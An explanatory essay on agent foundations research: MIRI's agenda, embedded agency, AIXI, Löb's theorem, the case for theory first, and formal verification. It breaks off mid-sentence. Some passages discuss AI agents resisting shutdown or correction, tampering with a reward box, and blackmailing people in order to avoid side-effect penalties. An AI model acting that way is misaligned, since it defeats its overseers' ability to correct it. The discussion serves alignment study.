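# Agent Foundations as AI Research: The Case for Theory First and the Objection to Black-Box Methods

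## What is agent foundations, and what would count as ordinary AI research?

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment research in which researchers look for formal definitions and theorems about agents, goals, beliefs and optimization. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began the program and laid it out in a 2014 agenda. A small number of researchers continue it.

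Most alignment researchers study trained networks. Developers build such a network from many simple arithmetic operations governed by adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure then changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs score well on some measure, such as predicting the next word of a text or pleasing a human rater. Today's leading language models were all made this way. Their developers chose the data and the measure but did not write the models' behavior line by line, so they have to find out afterwards, if they can, what the billions of weights compute.

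Agent foundations begins with the question of what an agent is. Alex Altair, in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, compares the hoped-for answer to Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about the motion of physical objects, and to the Church-Turing thesis. According to that thesis, a Turing machine, which is a very simple idealized computer, can compute exactly what a person could work out by following fixed rules. This definition of computation let mathematicians prove what computers can and cannot do. Altair wants a definition of "agent" that would support the same kind of reasoning about how powerful AI systems may act and how to build them safely, but says the field does not have one yet.

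### The 2014 agenda

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. This sense is stronger than the usual one and excludes a system that faithfully serves a malicious owner. They saw three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, specifying goals worth pursuing, and making sure the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their mistakes. Four of their six research topics (realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and reasoning about smarter successors) fell under the first challenge, which they called highly reliable agent design. The other two were corrigibility and value learning.

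Much of this comes down to one difficulty, which MIRI's researchers later named embedded agency. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain it with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses the buttons, and can hold the entire game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed channel for inputs and outputs, and because she is smaller than the world, she can't store a complete model of it. She can reason about and alter herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

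There is a good theory of Alexei. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealized agent that compares plans, where a plan *π* settles what to do after anything the agent might observe. At step *k* it takes the first action of the best plan, which is

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{q\text{ fits the history}}2^{-\ell(q)}\sum_{t=k}^{m}r_t(q,\pi)$$

The first sum represents the agent's beliefs. Each *q* is a computer program that might be the environment, and only programs whose output matches the observations and rewards so far count. A program of length ℓ(*q*) bits gets weight 2 to the power −ℓ(*q*), so a program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. The second sum adds up the rewards *r<sub>t</sub>* that *q* would give an agent following the plan, so the formula selects the plan with the highest expected total reward through step *m*.

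AIXI considers every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that if a second AIXI is part of the environment, the true environment is outside the class that the first one considers, and theorems that assume it is in that class no longer apply. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter (2025) examined an obvious fix, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions by the same rules as its observations. Researchers had mostly assumed, without proof, that this fix fails. Wyeth and Hutter obtained both positive and negative results.

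Decision theory, the study of what makes a choice the best one available, has the same problem. The textbook method is to work out what would happen under each action and choose the action with the best outcome. But a deterministic program embedded in a deterministic world will take exactly one action, so "what would happen" under the others needs a definition. Soares and Fallenstein's example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. Suppose a program plays against an exact copy of itself. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends defection, but the copy is bound to make the same move, so the program does better by cooperating. It is also unclear what counts as a copy, since the opponent might run the same algorithm in another programming language, or match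 the first player only 98% of the time.

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent as a short program that can refer to its own source code. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5 I get *x*, and if I take the 10 I get *y*". If it finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the 5, and otherwise the 10. If it searches long enough, it always takes the 5.

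The agent takes the 5 because it can prove the sentence "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0". Suppose a proof of this sentence exists. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5. The first half of the sentence is then true, and so is the second half, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the sentence would therefore make it true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem (1955), when a formal system can prove that a sentence's provability would imply its truth, it can prove the sentence itself. So the proof exists, and the agent finds it and takes the 5 instead of the 10, however long it thinks. The set-up slightly favors this result, as Demski and Garrabrant admit, since their program takes the 5 on finding a proof and takes the 10 only by default. Without that asymmetry, the choice depends on the order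 in which the agent searches for proofs, which is not much better.

Logical uncertainty is doubt about what follows from facts one already knows. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate it with a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine that sends a ball to one of two exits. Ordinary probability theory handles doubt about which machine is in the box, but it assumes that anyone who knew the machine would also know where the ball comes out. Real reasoners, human or artificial, can have the full blueprint and still be unsure because working through it takes too long.

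The next topic is how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself, which Soares and Fallenstein call Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The agent has to reason about its successor in general terms, because if it could check in advance what the successor would do in every situation, it would already be as smart. An agent that uses formal logic cannot simply argue that its own reasoning is sound and that its successor's must be too because it reasons the same way. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that no practical AI will reason by formal proof alone, but argued that many of the obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics.

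MIRI's *Research* page gives the standard definition of corrigibility: a system is corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite default incentives to resist. These incentives come from having a goal at all, because an agent will usually achieve less of its goal if someone switches it off or reprograms it. Soares and Fallenstein reduce the matter to a toy version, the shutdown problem, which is to write preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button but give it no reason to prevent or cause the press. A penalty for deception would not be enough, because the agent would still have reason to resist correction in ways that fall outside the technical definition of "deception". Soares and Fallenstein knew of one partial solution in 2014.

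Value learning is the problem of teaching an agent goals from examples, since nobody can write out human intentions in full. If the training examples label scenes of happy people as good, the simplest rule that fits them may be that human-shaped things mimicking happiness are good, and cheap animatronics would satisfy that rule. Demski and Garrabrant added subsystem alignment to these topics. This is the worry that a search over a rich enough space of programs will find one that is itself an optimizer with its own goals.

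### Who works on it now

MIRI has since moved most of its effort to policy, and alignment research is now a fairly small part of what it does. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* has the best head count of the rest of the field, though it is rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. The review lists eight people under agent foundations, including Altair and Abram Demski, but gives no staff estimate. For neighboring lines of work, it estimates 1 to 10 full-time equivalents each on agents that modify themselves safely, formal models of corrigibility, and John Wentworth's theory of natural abstractions (how different minds come to share concepts), plus 3 on Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. That is at most 33 in total across the four. Its figure for "iterative alignment", the everyday work of adjusting models by their outputs, is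 above 500.

The picture is similar for conferences. For the third Agent Foundations meeting, at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the organizers planned for about 35 people, according to Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*. ILIAD, a broader conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, was planned for 150 to 200 people in Berkeley that August, with agent foundations as one of several topics.

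### What people mean by "black box"

A black box is a system known only by its inputs and outputs. People who work on agent foundations often object to black boxes, and they may have any of three things in mind.

One is an opaque hypothesis inside an AI's own model of the world. AIXI's hypotheses are of this kind. Each is a program that produces observations, and AIXI keeps or discards it by comparing its output with what AIXI has observed. This is enough for prediction, but if an agent's goal concerns something in the world, such as the quantity of diamond, someone or something must also locate the diamond inside the program, where nothing is labeled. Soares and Fallenstein call this the ontology identification problem, an ontology being the set of objects and categories in which a mind or program describes the world.

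Another kind of black box is a trained network that its makers cannot explain. The developers can read every weight, but there are billions of them and no explanation of what each one does. Demski and Garrabrant mean this kind when they describe current optimization methods as "finding a bunch of stuff that we don't understand" and seeing whether it does the job.

The phrase can also describe a safety method. Arb Research uses "black-box safety" for work that aims to understand and control how current models behave, and "white-box safety" for interpretability. Interpretability researchers study a trained network's weights and internal activity to try to explain what it computes.

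Interpretability tries to look inside a system, so an objection to black-box methods is not by itself an objection to interpretability. Someone who distrusts behavioral testing has a reason to want interpretability to succeed. Some of the theory also depends on it. According to Arb Research, one aim of the natural abstractions work is to find the concepts that structure a system's understanding and use them to inspect the system, which requires access to its internals. The disagreement is over whether researchers can understand what they find without first having a theory of what to look for.

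### Three tests of ordinary research

"Ordinary AI research" could mean many things, but three requirements cover most of what people want from it: its claims can be checked by proof or experiment, outsiders can judge the work and build on it, and the work is relevant to systems that people actually build.

The 2026 reviewer guidelines for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, are a useful outside standard for all three. NeurIPS asks reviewers to check whether theory or experiment supports a paper's claims, and tells them not to penalize a theory paper for having no experiments. The five-and-ten argument would meet that standard. Definitions are harder to check, because no proof can show that a formula for "agent" captures what people meant by the word. Altair instead uses a set of examples that any definition of optimization should handle sensibly, such as biological evolution,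 a ball rolling downhill, and a bottle cap that keeps the water in. Altair would not rule out experiments, but thinks that running some now would mean doing it only because experiments are considered good science, without expecting to learn anything.

NeurIPS asks whether others are likely to use a paper's ideas, and says that a superbly written paper lets an expert reproduce its results. Altair accepts a similar standard, saying that a researcher who can't eventually persuade others that a concept is sound may be wrong about it. But Altair also warns that parts of the agenda may make no sense to readers outside the rationalist community, the online circle around the forum LessWrong, where much of this work appears.

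Requiring work to bear on real systems is stricter than the NeurIPS standard for theory papers, which can be accepted for a new abstraction or a solved open problem. Agent foundations can't rely on that looser standard, because its practitioners justify it by its use in making AI safe. Altair wants results that apply to the real world, "even if through a long chain of approximations", and the length of that chain matters a good deal.

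A field can pass one of these tests and fail another. The five-and-ten theorem is correct even if nobody ever builds an agent that acts by searching for proofs. An AI company's unpublished training recipe may shape a product used by millions of people, but nobody outside the company can examine the recipe.

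## Why do its proponents call it engineering and not philosophy?

Proponents of agent foundations consider their problem an engineering one because they expect somebody to build very powerful AI systems and think the builders will need answers to the questions in the 2014 agenda before switching those systems on. Many of these questions sound philosophical, and philosophers have argued for centuries about what a choice is and how to reason under uncertainty. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, describes the methods as "almost exclusively mathematical (or arguably philosophical)".

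### The argument

Nate Soares, the first author of the 2014 agenda, set out the reasoning in *MIRI's Approach* (2015). In steps, it goes like this:

1. Some AI systems will be so powerful that nobody could undo a serious failure. Such a system has to work before trial and error can correct it.
2. Tests alone will not give enough confidence beforehand, because a powerful search can find solutions that depend on something the testers left out.
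3. The builders therefore need to know why the system works.
4. They can't know this today, because some of the basic concepts are missing.
5. So researchers have to find those concepts first.

Soares mostly takes the lack of a second chance for granted and spends more time on the limits of testing. His example is a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies the best of many candidate designs, to produce an oscillator. One of the resulting circuits did not use the capacitors a human designer would have used. The tracks on its circuit board acted as a radio receiver, and it amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board would not have revealed this unless someone had thought to simulate radio reception. Soares illustrates the missing concepts with goals that nobody would know how to program even on a computer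 the size of Jupiter.

Jacob Cannell, commenting on the essay, asked why developers couldn't test for safety long before a system becomes superintelligent, say on a population of a hundred childlike AIs, and keep the safest designs as the population grows more capable. If lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones, developers could still learn by trial and error. There is also a gap between the last two steps, since developers might discover the missing concepts while building. Soares responds to that objection by appealing to history.

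### Chess, computation and probability

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a machine that appeared to play chess, must have a person hidden inside. He was right, but he also believed that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculating machine such as Charles Babbage's follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move necessarily follows from another.

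Claude Shannon's 1950 paper explained how a computer could play perfectly. Score a finished game 1 if White wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black wins. The value *v* of any other position *s* then depends on the positions *s′* that one legal move can reach:

$$v(s)=\begin{cases}\max_{s'} v(s') & \text{if White is to move}\\ \min_{s'} v(s') & \text{if Black is to move}\end{cases}$$

Working backward from the ends of all possible chess games would give a best move in every position. No computer could complete this calculation, since Shannon estimated the number of possible games at around 10<sup>120</sup>. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in a match in 1997, searched a small part of the tree of possible games and estimated the value of the positions where it stopped.

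Poe lacked an idea that better gears could not have supplied. Once Shannon had the idea, programmers still faced decades of work, but they knew what they were approximating. Soares thinks alignment is still at Poe's stage. The comparison is imperfect because chess came with an exact definition of winning, so Shannon only had to find a method. Alignment researchers are still looking for a definition of winning as well.

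Alan Turing's theory of computation dates from 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. Altair presented Turing as trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Readers objected that Turing was answering a question in pure mathematics, David Hilbert's decision problem, which was to find a mechanical procedure to settle any statement of formal logic. If they are right, the case shows that theory can come before a machine and help its builders, but not that someone can solve an engineering problem in advance by setting out to do so. Altair also doubts that Archimedes could have discovered the theory of computation, because people need some experience that points them toward the right concepts, but thinks today's researchers have enough experience of agents.

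Soares considers probability an especially good parallel, because mathematicians reasoned their way into paradoxes about it for so long. A famous one asks for the chance that a "random" chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle. The answer is 1/3 if you pick two random endpoints, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles, and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Andrey Kolmogorov's axioms of 1933 require a set Ω of possible outcomes and a rule *P* that assigns probabilities to events, with

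$$P(A)\ge 0,\qquad P(\Omega)=1,\qquad P(A_1\cup A_2\cup\dots)=P(A_1)+P(A_2)+\dots$$

where the last equation holds for events that exclude one another. Anyone who follows these rules has to say which *P* "random" refers to, and the paradox disappears because the three answers belong to three different questions.

The theory also helps people whose systems only approximate it. By Bayes' rule, a reasoner multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by how well it predicts the evidence, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. A designer who knows this can find things a system will never learn by looking for hypotheses with a prior of zero. But insurers and gamblers had worked with probabilities for centuries before Kolmogorov gave the theory its formal foundations in 1933.

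### Aiming at the Moon

Proponents also compare aligning AI without a better understanding of agents to flying to the Moon without calculus or Newtonian physics. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) credits the analogy to MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Yudkowsky's 2018 version, imaginary engineers have aircraft and basic rockets but have never heard of Newton's laws. The obvious plan is to point the rocket at the Moon and steer along the way. A small institute instead studies an ideal cannon on a perfectly round, airless Earth and asks how fast a cannonball must be fired to circle the Earth forever.

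With Newton's laws, this takes one line. The ball stays up if gravity bends its path just as fast as the ground curves away, which happens when *v*²/*R* = *g*, with *R* the Earth's radius and *g* the acceleration due to gravity:

$$v=\sqrt{gR}\approx\sqrt{9.8\times 6{,}370{,}000}\approx 7{,}900\ \text{meters per second}$$

Satellites in low orbit travel at about this speed, although nobody launches them with a cannon. An earlier essay on the same theme, *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, distinguishes this kind of work from making the launch safe and from choosing a landing site. A rocket can launch safely toward a carefully chosen landing site and still miss the Moon.

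The story explains well why someone would work on an unrealistic problem, but it is weak evidence because the reader already knows that Newton's laws exist and sides with the institute from the start. Nobody knows whether agents obey laws that compact. Real rocketry also relies on failure. Zvi (2023) recounts in *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2* that when a SpaceX rocket blew up in 2023, the company was expected to repair the launch pad and try again.

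Altair has a better example of work without a second chance in the nuclear physicists who got the first reactions and detonations "(mostly) right on the first try". They relied on experiments as well as theory. Before starting the first self-sustaining reactor in 1942, Enrico Fermi's group built and measured a series of smaller piles that could not sustain a reaction, and theory let them extrapolate from the small piles to the large one. This supports both Altair and Cannell, since you can learn more about strong systems from testing weak ones if you have a theory that connects the two.

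### Selected successes

One commenter on Altair's essay objected that these histories cover only the mathematics that turned out to be useful, though the vast majority of mathematics never does. The commenter added that computation may be unusual in having such a neat definition, so comparing agents to it assumes the disputed point that agents have one too.

Another reader replied that scientists forget most experiments too. The reader argued that much scientific progress has depended on a few concepts that people reached largely by thinking, such as Galileo's instantaneous velocity, Einstein's account of simultaneity and Turing's machines, so the approach can be worth pursuing despite a low success rate if the rare successes are valuable enough. The first commenter answered that those ideas lasted because scientists checked them against observation and threw out the ones that failed. There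 is a separate dispute about whether experiments can do the same for agent foundations yet. Neither side gave figures for the success rate.

It can also take a long time to find out whether formal work is useful. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement. Gavran (2026) recalls in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that people long considered it useful in a few niches at best. Interest has jumped in the past two years, mainly because AI now writes so much code and makes the proofs easier to produce.

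In other cases practice came first. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the first theory of its limits in 1824. In modern terms, an engine that takes in heat at temperature *T*<sub>h</sub> and gives it off at *T*<sub>c</sub> can turn at most a fraction 1 − *T*<sub>c</sub>/*T*<sub>h</sub> of that heat into work. With temperatures of 450 and 300 kelvin, the limit is one third. Carnot's result showed engineers how much they could still improve their engines and that hotter steam would raise the limit. But steam engines had already been running for over a century, during which boilers burst and killed people, and engineers learned to build better ones.

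Soares and Cannell dispute an example from AI itself, the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from large sets of hand-written rules. Soares argued that their builders would have been wrong to conclude that messy rules were the best anyone would ever do, because Judea Pearl and others went on to develop probabilistic graphical models, a principled way to represent which uncertain facts depend on which. Cannell answered that these models soon replaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis. Ad hoc systems dominated vision, speech and robotics for decades more, until neural networks displaced many of them. Soares concedes in his essay that researchers were making those networks more capable without a theory of why they worked so well.

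The precedents show that people have sometimes found the right formal concept before anyone built the machine that needed it, and that the concept can help builders who only approximate it. We can't infer from them how likely this is for agents. They also suggest that finding the concept can take a very long time, since 114 years passed between Poe's essay and Shannon's paper. The builders of steam engines and neural networks managed without a theory because they could fail and try again, so the case for doing theory first depends heavily on whether the builders of powerful AI will be able to do the same.

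### Four ways the theory could help

Even if researchers find the missing concepts, it is not obvious how this would make an AI system safer. Rice and Manheim found that people on both sides had different answers in mind, and they sorted these answers into four cases for highly reliable agent design.

The most modest claim is incidental utility, meaning only that the research is of some use. Wei Dai, for example, has argued that decision theory helps people understand how an AI with a flawed decision procedure might fail. This claim is easy to defend but gives no reason to prefer the work to other safety research. The research could also do harm if its results make AI more capable without making it safer, which Dai has given as a reason for leaving decision theory.

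Deconfusion is MIRI's word for replacing a muddled concept with one precise enough to reason with, as Kolmogorov did for "random". The phrase "what would happen if" is similarly muddled, and it causes the trouble in the five-and-ten problem. Soares expects a better understanding of questions like this to help with deception, unstable goals and other failures all at once. Abram Demski supports the work for the same reason, though he doesn't believe there is one true theory of rationality to find. Critics reply that machine-learning research clears up confusions too. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, also thinks the theories will stay too imprecise to build on. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if it can support at least two further levels of abstraction, as when economists get from personal preferences to markets and from markets to inflation. An imprecise theory supports one level at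 most, and several levels may separate a clearer idea of agency from a safe product.

In the precise specification case, the theory would be exact enough to build an agent from the ground up. Demski expects this to be possible eventually. Yudkowsky once wrote that success in AI would take enough mastery of rationality to build a reasoner "out of toothpicks and rubber bands". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects that good reasoning may be messy in its details, with no elegant theory behind it. Daniel Dewey, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, doubted that even a precise theory would help, because AIXI, which is close to this kind of work, does not seem to have been applicable to real systems. The theory would also come too late if somebody built a powerful AI by other means first.

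Prediction asks for a theory that can take any agent, however its makers produced it, and say roughly how it will behave. Wentworth, who wants such a theory, compares it to statistical mechanics. Quantum mechanics in principle determines what a gas will do, but nobody can calculate much of interest that way without the statistical theory on top. Let *P*(*x*) mean "we can understand and predict how the AI system *x* will act". Precise specification needs one system for which this is true, and prediction needs it to be true of all of them:

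$$\exists x\,P(x)\qquad\text{versus}\qquad\forall x\,P(x)$$

Prediction is therefore much harder, and all of the critics' objections to precise theories also apply to it. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for prediction, although some critics seemed to think it was MIRI's goal. But of the two, only prediction would cover today's trained networks as they are. Precise specification would help only if developers switched to building AI differently.

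### Precise specification and the 123 libraries

Conventional software can be formally verified only against an exact requirement. Wayne (2019), in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, treats writing such requirements as a separate field of study, called formal specification.

Verifying software has recently become much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The team started with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. It turned these tests into formal specifications automatically, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and Claude then wrote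 about 180 million lines of proof for the Rocq proof checker. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the scope. For 239 entry points, the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions on any input under 64 megabytes, within a model of a RISC-V processor and a Linux environment. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could cover them. In simplified form, the part about memory is

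$$\forall x\;\forall t:\quad |x|<64\text{ MB}\;\Rightarrow\;\mathrm{accessed}_t(x)\subseteq\mathrm{allowed}_t(x)$$

In words, for every input *x*, at every step *t*, the program touches only memory it is allowed to touch. Every term in this sentence has an exact meaning in the model of the processor. Some requirements beyond not crashing are exact too. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, conforms to a published technical standard, which already defined correct behavior.

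A formal specification for an AI assistant might start "for every request, the system does", but nobody can yet finish that sentence in terms a proof checker would accept. "What the user intends" does not refer to anything in a model of a processor. A language model could run entirely on formally verified software and still deceive its user.

The requirement can also be misstated without anyone noticing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a test in which an AI tool had to translate into formal language the deliberately false claim that if 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The tool declared *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, so the condition is never true and the false claim becomes provable, by the same rule about "if" statements that causes the agent's error in the five-and-ten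 problem. In another study they cite, 89.5% of an AI agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements passed the software's checks, but only 60.5% matched the original meaning.

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the bottleneck. Wayne (2026) says more bluntly in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify".

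This helps the case for agent foundations, whose researchers want exact statements of things that people currently say only loosely, but it does not show that working from theory is the way to get them. The specifications for the 123 libraries came from tests that working programmers had written for practical reasons. The older example, seL4, is an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines with a proof that its code does exactly what its specification requires. That specification took experts years of work, even though people already had a fairly good idea of what an operating system was supposed to do.

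## How do its researchers choose their problems?

An exact account of "what the user intends" is too big to attack all at once, so researchers who work from theory have to decide where to start, and they have no superhuman AI on which to try out their guesses. MIRI published its procedure in 2015, when its research team had three members. They began by asking which parts of the challenge would still defeat them in a much easier version, such as one with unlimited computing power and a very simple goal. They then kept a problem only if it was:

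- tractable, meaning that people could do useful mathematics on it today
- uncrowded, meaning that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve it anyway
- critical, meaning that nobody could safely hand it to a machine before people had solved it themselves

Soares expected few people to dispute the filters. The opening question was more controversial, because MIRI was betting that the problems found by asking it would matter whatever kind of AI people eventually built.

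Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda also required tools to be "focused", meaning that they would help people build aligned systems in particular and not just more intelligent ones. The preference for uncrowded topics could exclude important work. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of program verification, which they considered crucial for very reliable software but left out because many people already studied it.

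Researchers who start with a different question choose different problems. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, also at MIRI, asked in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016) which design principles would keep learning systems aligned as they became more capable. Their eight research areas deal with giving a system the right objective and limiting the damage when the objective is slightly wrong.

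### One problem that passes and one that fails

Logical uncertainty, the doubt about what follows from known facts, passes. Pierre de Fermat believed that 4,294,967,297 was a prime number. In 1732 Leonhard Euler found that it equals 641 × 6,700,417. Fermat knew the rules of arithmetic as well as Euler did, and those rules settle the matter. Ordinary probability theory requires that

$$\text{if } \varphi \text{ implies } \psi, \text{ then } P(\varphi)\le P(\psi)$$

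so anyone who is certain of the rules of arithmetic must also be certain that the number is not prime. Fermat broke this requirement, and so will any reasoner with limited time. What probability should Fermat have given?

The first step is to make the problem easier and see whether it goes away. The easier version lets the reasoner compute for as long as it likes but always leaves some questions that it has not settled yet, because a computer with no limits at all would simply factor the number. The goal is then to find any program, however slow, that gives sensible probabilities for those questions and improves them as it goes. In 2014 nobody had a satisfactory one. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, the original version of the agenda, reported that Hutter and colleagues had defined a desirable starting set of probabilities in 2013, but that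 Sawin and Demski had proved the same year that no program could even approximate it. It wasn't clear which properties to ask for, or which were possible.

Logical uncertainty passed the filter for tractability because someone can write a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when a given machine drops its ball through the top exit. This turns doubt about machines into doubt about sentences, which mathematicians know how to study. Whether the problem was uncrowded is more debatable, since the literature went back to 1955 and included a fair number of authors, but most researchers could use game theory and standard probability without touching the question. The problem also looked critical. An AI told to find good rules for reasoning under logical uncertainty would already have to reason under it, and people who had not solved the problem themselves could not tell whether the AI's answer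 was right. So logical uncertainty made the list, and in 2016 MIRI published an algorithm for it, called logical induction.

Raising the accuracy of image recognition is ruled out at the first step, because a brute-force method exists. If a box displayed a picture, asked a question about it and scored the answer, a version of AIXI that considers only programs up to some length would get very good at answering. There are about 10<sup>301</sup> programs of up to 1,000 bits, which is only 125 characters of text, so nobody will ever run this. But the remaining problem is to find a more efficient method. Soares adds that the box must be indestructible, since otherwise the highest-scoring plan may be to break it open and make it give full marks forever.

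Improving computer vision would not have passed the filters either. It is tractable, but it was already among the busiest areas of AI. It isn't critical, because, as Soares and Fallenstein point out, a capable automated engineer could improve computer vision even if its own vision were poor. Computer vision has become much more accurate without help from alignment theorists.

### Unbounded analysis

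Researchers at MIRI call it unbounded analysis when they study a problem as if computing power were unlimited. The logic is simple. Let *B* mean "we know a program that solves the problem on a real computer" and *U* mean "we know a program that solves it on an unlimited one". Any program that runs on a real computer also runs on an unlimited one, so

$$B\Rightarrow U,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \neg U\Rightarrow\neg B$$

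If we can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, we lack something other than faster hardware. It may be information rather than a concept. No computer can predict next week's lottery numbers, for example, because it doesn't have the necessary information. MIRI's thought experiments therefore assume plentiful information as well as computing power. In one, an imaginary diamond-making machine has internet access and its own laboratories, but nobody knows what program to give it.

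A solution that assumes unlimited computing power does not guarantee a practical one, and some such solutions are much less practical than others. Shannon's method for perfect chess would eventually finish, but AIXI is uncomputable. The probabilities that Hutter and colleagues defined in 2013 are even less practical, since no program can get steadily closer to them.

A solution that assumes unlimited computing power can also leave out the hard part of the problem. For example, an agent with enough computing power could check its successor by simulating it, but only if the successor is smaller than the agent. Vingean reflection concerns successors that are smarter than the agent, so this solution doesn't address it. Researchers usually respond by stating exactly what went wrong, adding a requirement that rules it out, and trying again.

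Unlimited computing power isn't always the simplification that helps. Alex Turner, in *Problem relaxation as a tactic*, describes getting stuck in 2018 on how to penalize an AI for its side effects. If the AI is to blame for every broken vase, it will stop people from breaking their own. If it is to blame only for what counts as its own fault, it has a reason to blackmail people into breaking vases for it. After an hour at a whiteboard Turner tried assuming infinite computing power, which didn't help. Assuming a perfect model of the world didn't help either. Then Turner assumed that someone had written down exactly what people value, and the answer was almost trivial. The harm is the loss in people's ability to get what they value. Since nobody has such a list, Turner replaced it with a collection of *N* other goals and penalized any change in the agent's ability to achieve them. In its usual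 form the penalty for taking action *a* in situation *s* is

$$\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|$$

where *Q<sub>i</sub>* measures how well the agent could still achieve goal *i*, ∅ means doing nothing, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. Turner has since found loopholes in it, though not obvious ones. Turner also warns that the tactic works badly on a problem that isn't well posed, such as free will. Critics who doubt that "agent" has a neat definition could say the same of much of agent foundations.

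### Are the limits the real problem?

A chess program that searches every possible game doesn't need anything we would call skill at chess. One could argue that intelligence in general also consists of doing well with limited time and memory. If so, a researcher who starts by removing those limits is no longer studying intelligence.

Several people raised versions of this objection with Soares in 2015. Cannell suggested that more computing power might even make alignment harder. Soares answered that you can always leave the extra power unused. That is true, but it misses part of Cannell's point, which was that assuming infinite computing power can lead researchers away from the right idea. For example, the sensible way to simulate an infinite universe is to compute only the parts that someone looks at, so that the amount of computation does not depend on the size of the universe. A researcher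 who assumes infinite computing power has no reason to think of this.

Another commenter applied the point to one of MIRI's own problems, how an AI's goal could survive a change in its basic picture of the world. An AI with unlimited computing power can replace all its rough models with one exact model and then find that its goal no longer refers to anything in it. An AI with limited computing power never has an exact model and switches between several rough ones, so the problem becomes how to keep those models connected to one another. The commenter thought that anyone building a capable AI would have to solve that version anyway. If so, that version would fail MIRI's filter for uncrowded problems, and the original passed only because it assumed unlimited computing power.

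Eli Sennesh raised a more technical worry. Two machines with unlimited time run into paradoxes when they try to reason about each other, but some of these paradoxes may disappear when both have fixed limits on their computing resources. Sennesh preferred theorems that account for these limits, such as one showing that a design grows more cautious at a known rate as its resources increase.

Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for exact solutions and would happily accept an answer full of statistical approximations. It was trying to find where people were still confused. Soares then asked Cannell to imagine meeting a future programmer who knows how to build a general AI, and asking how the AI models the world. Soares strongly expected the programmer to explain the method rather than say it was just a big neural network that had trained for a long time. Developers of today's language models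 would have to give an answer much closer to the second. Cannell's side better predicted how people would build capable systems, although Soares considers building them that way dangerous.

### Guarantees for agents that learn

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic program accepts much of the objection and keeps the theory. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) starts from AIXI and lists what is wrong with it, and the first item is that real agents work under tight limits on computation. The second is that AIXI does best only on average across all the worlds it considers, which promises nothing about the one it is in. Kosoy wants a guarantee for each world in some broad class. The usual measure is regret, the reward an agent loses by not knowing at the start which world *μ* it is in:

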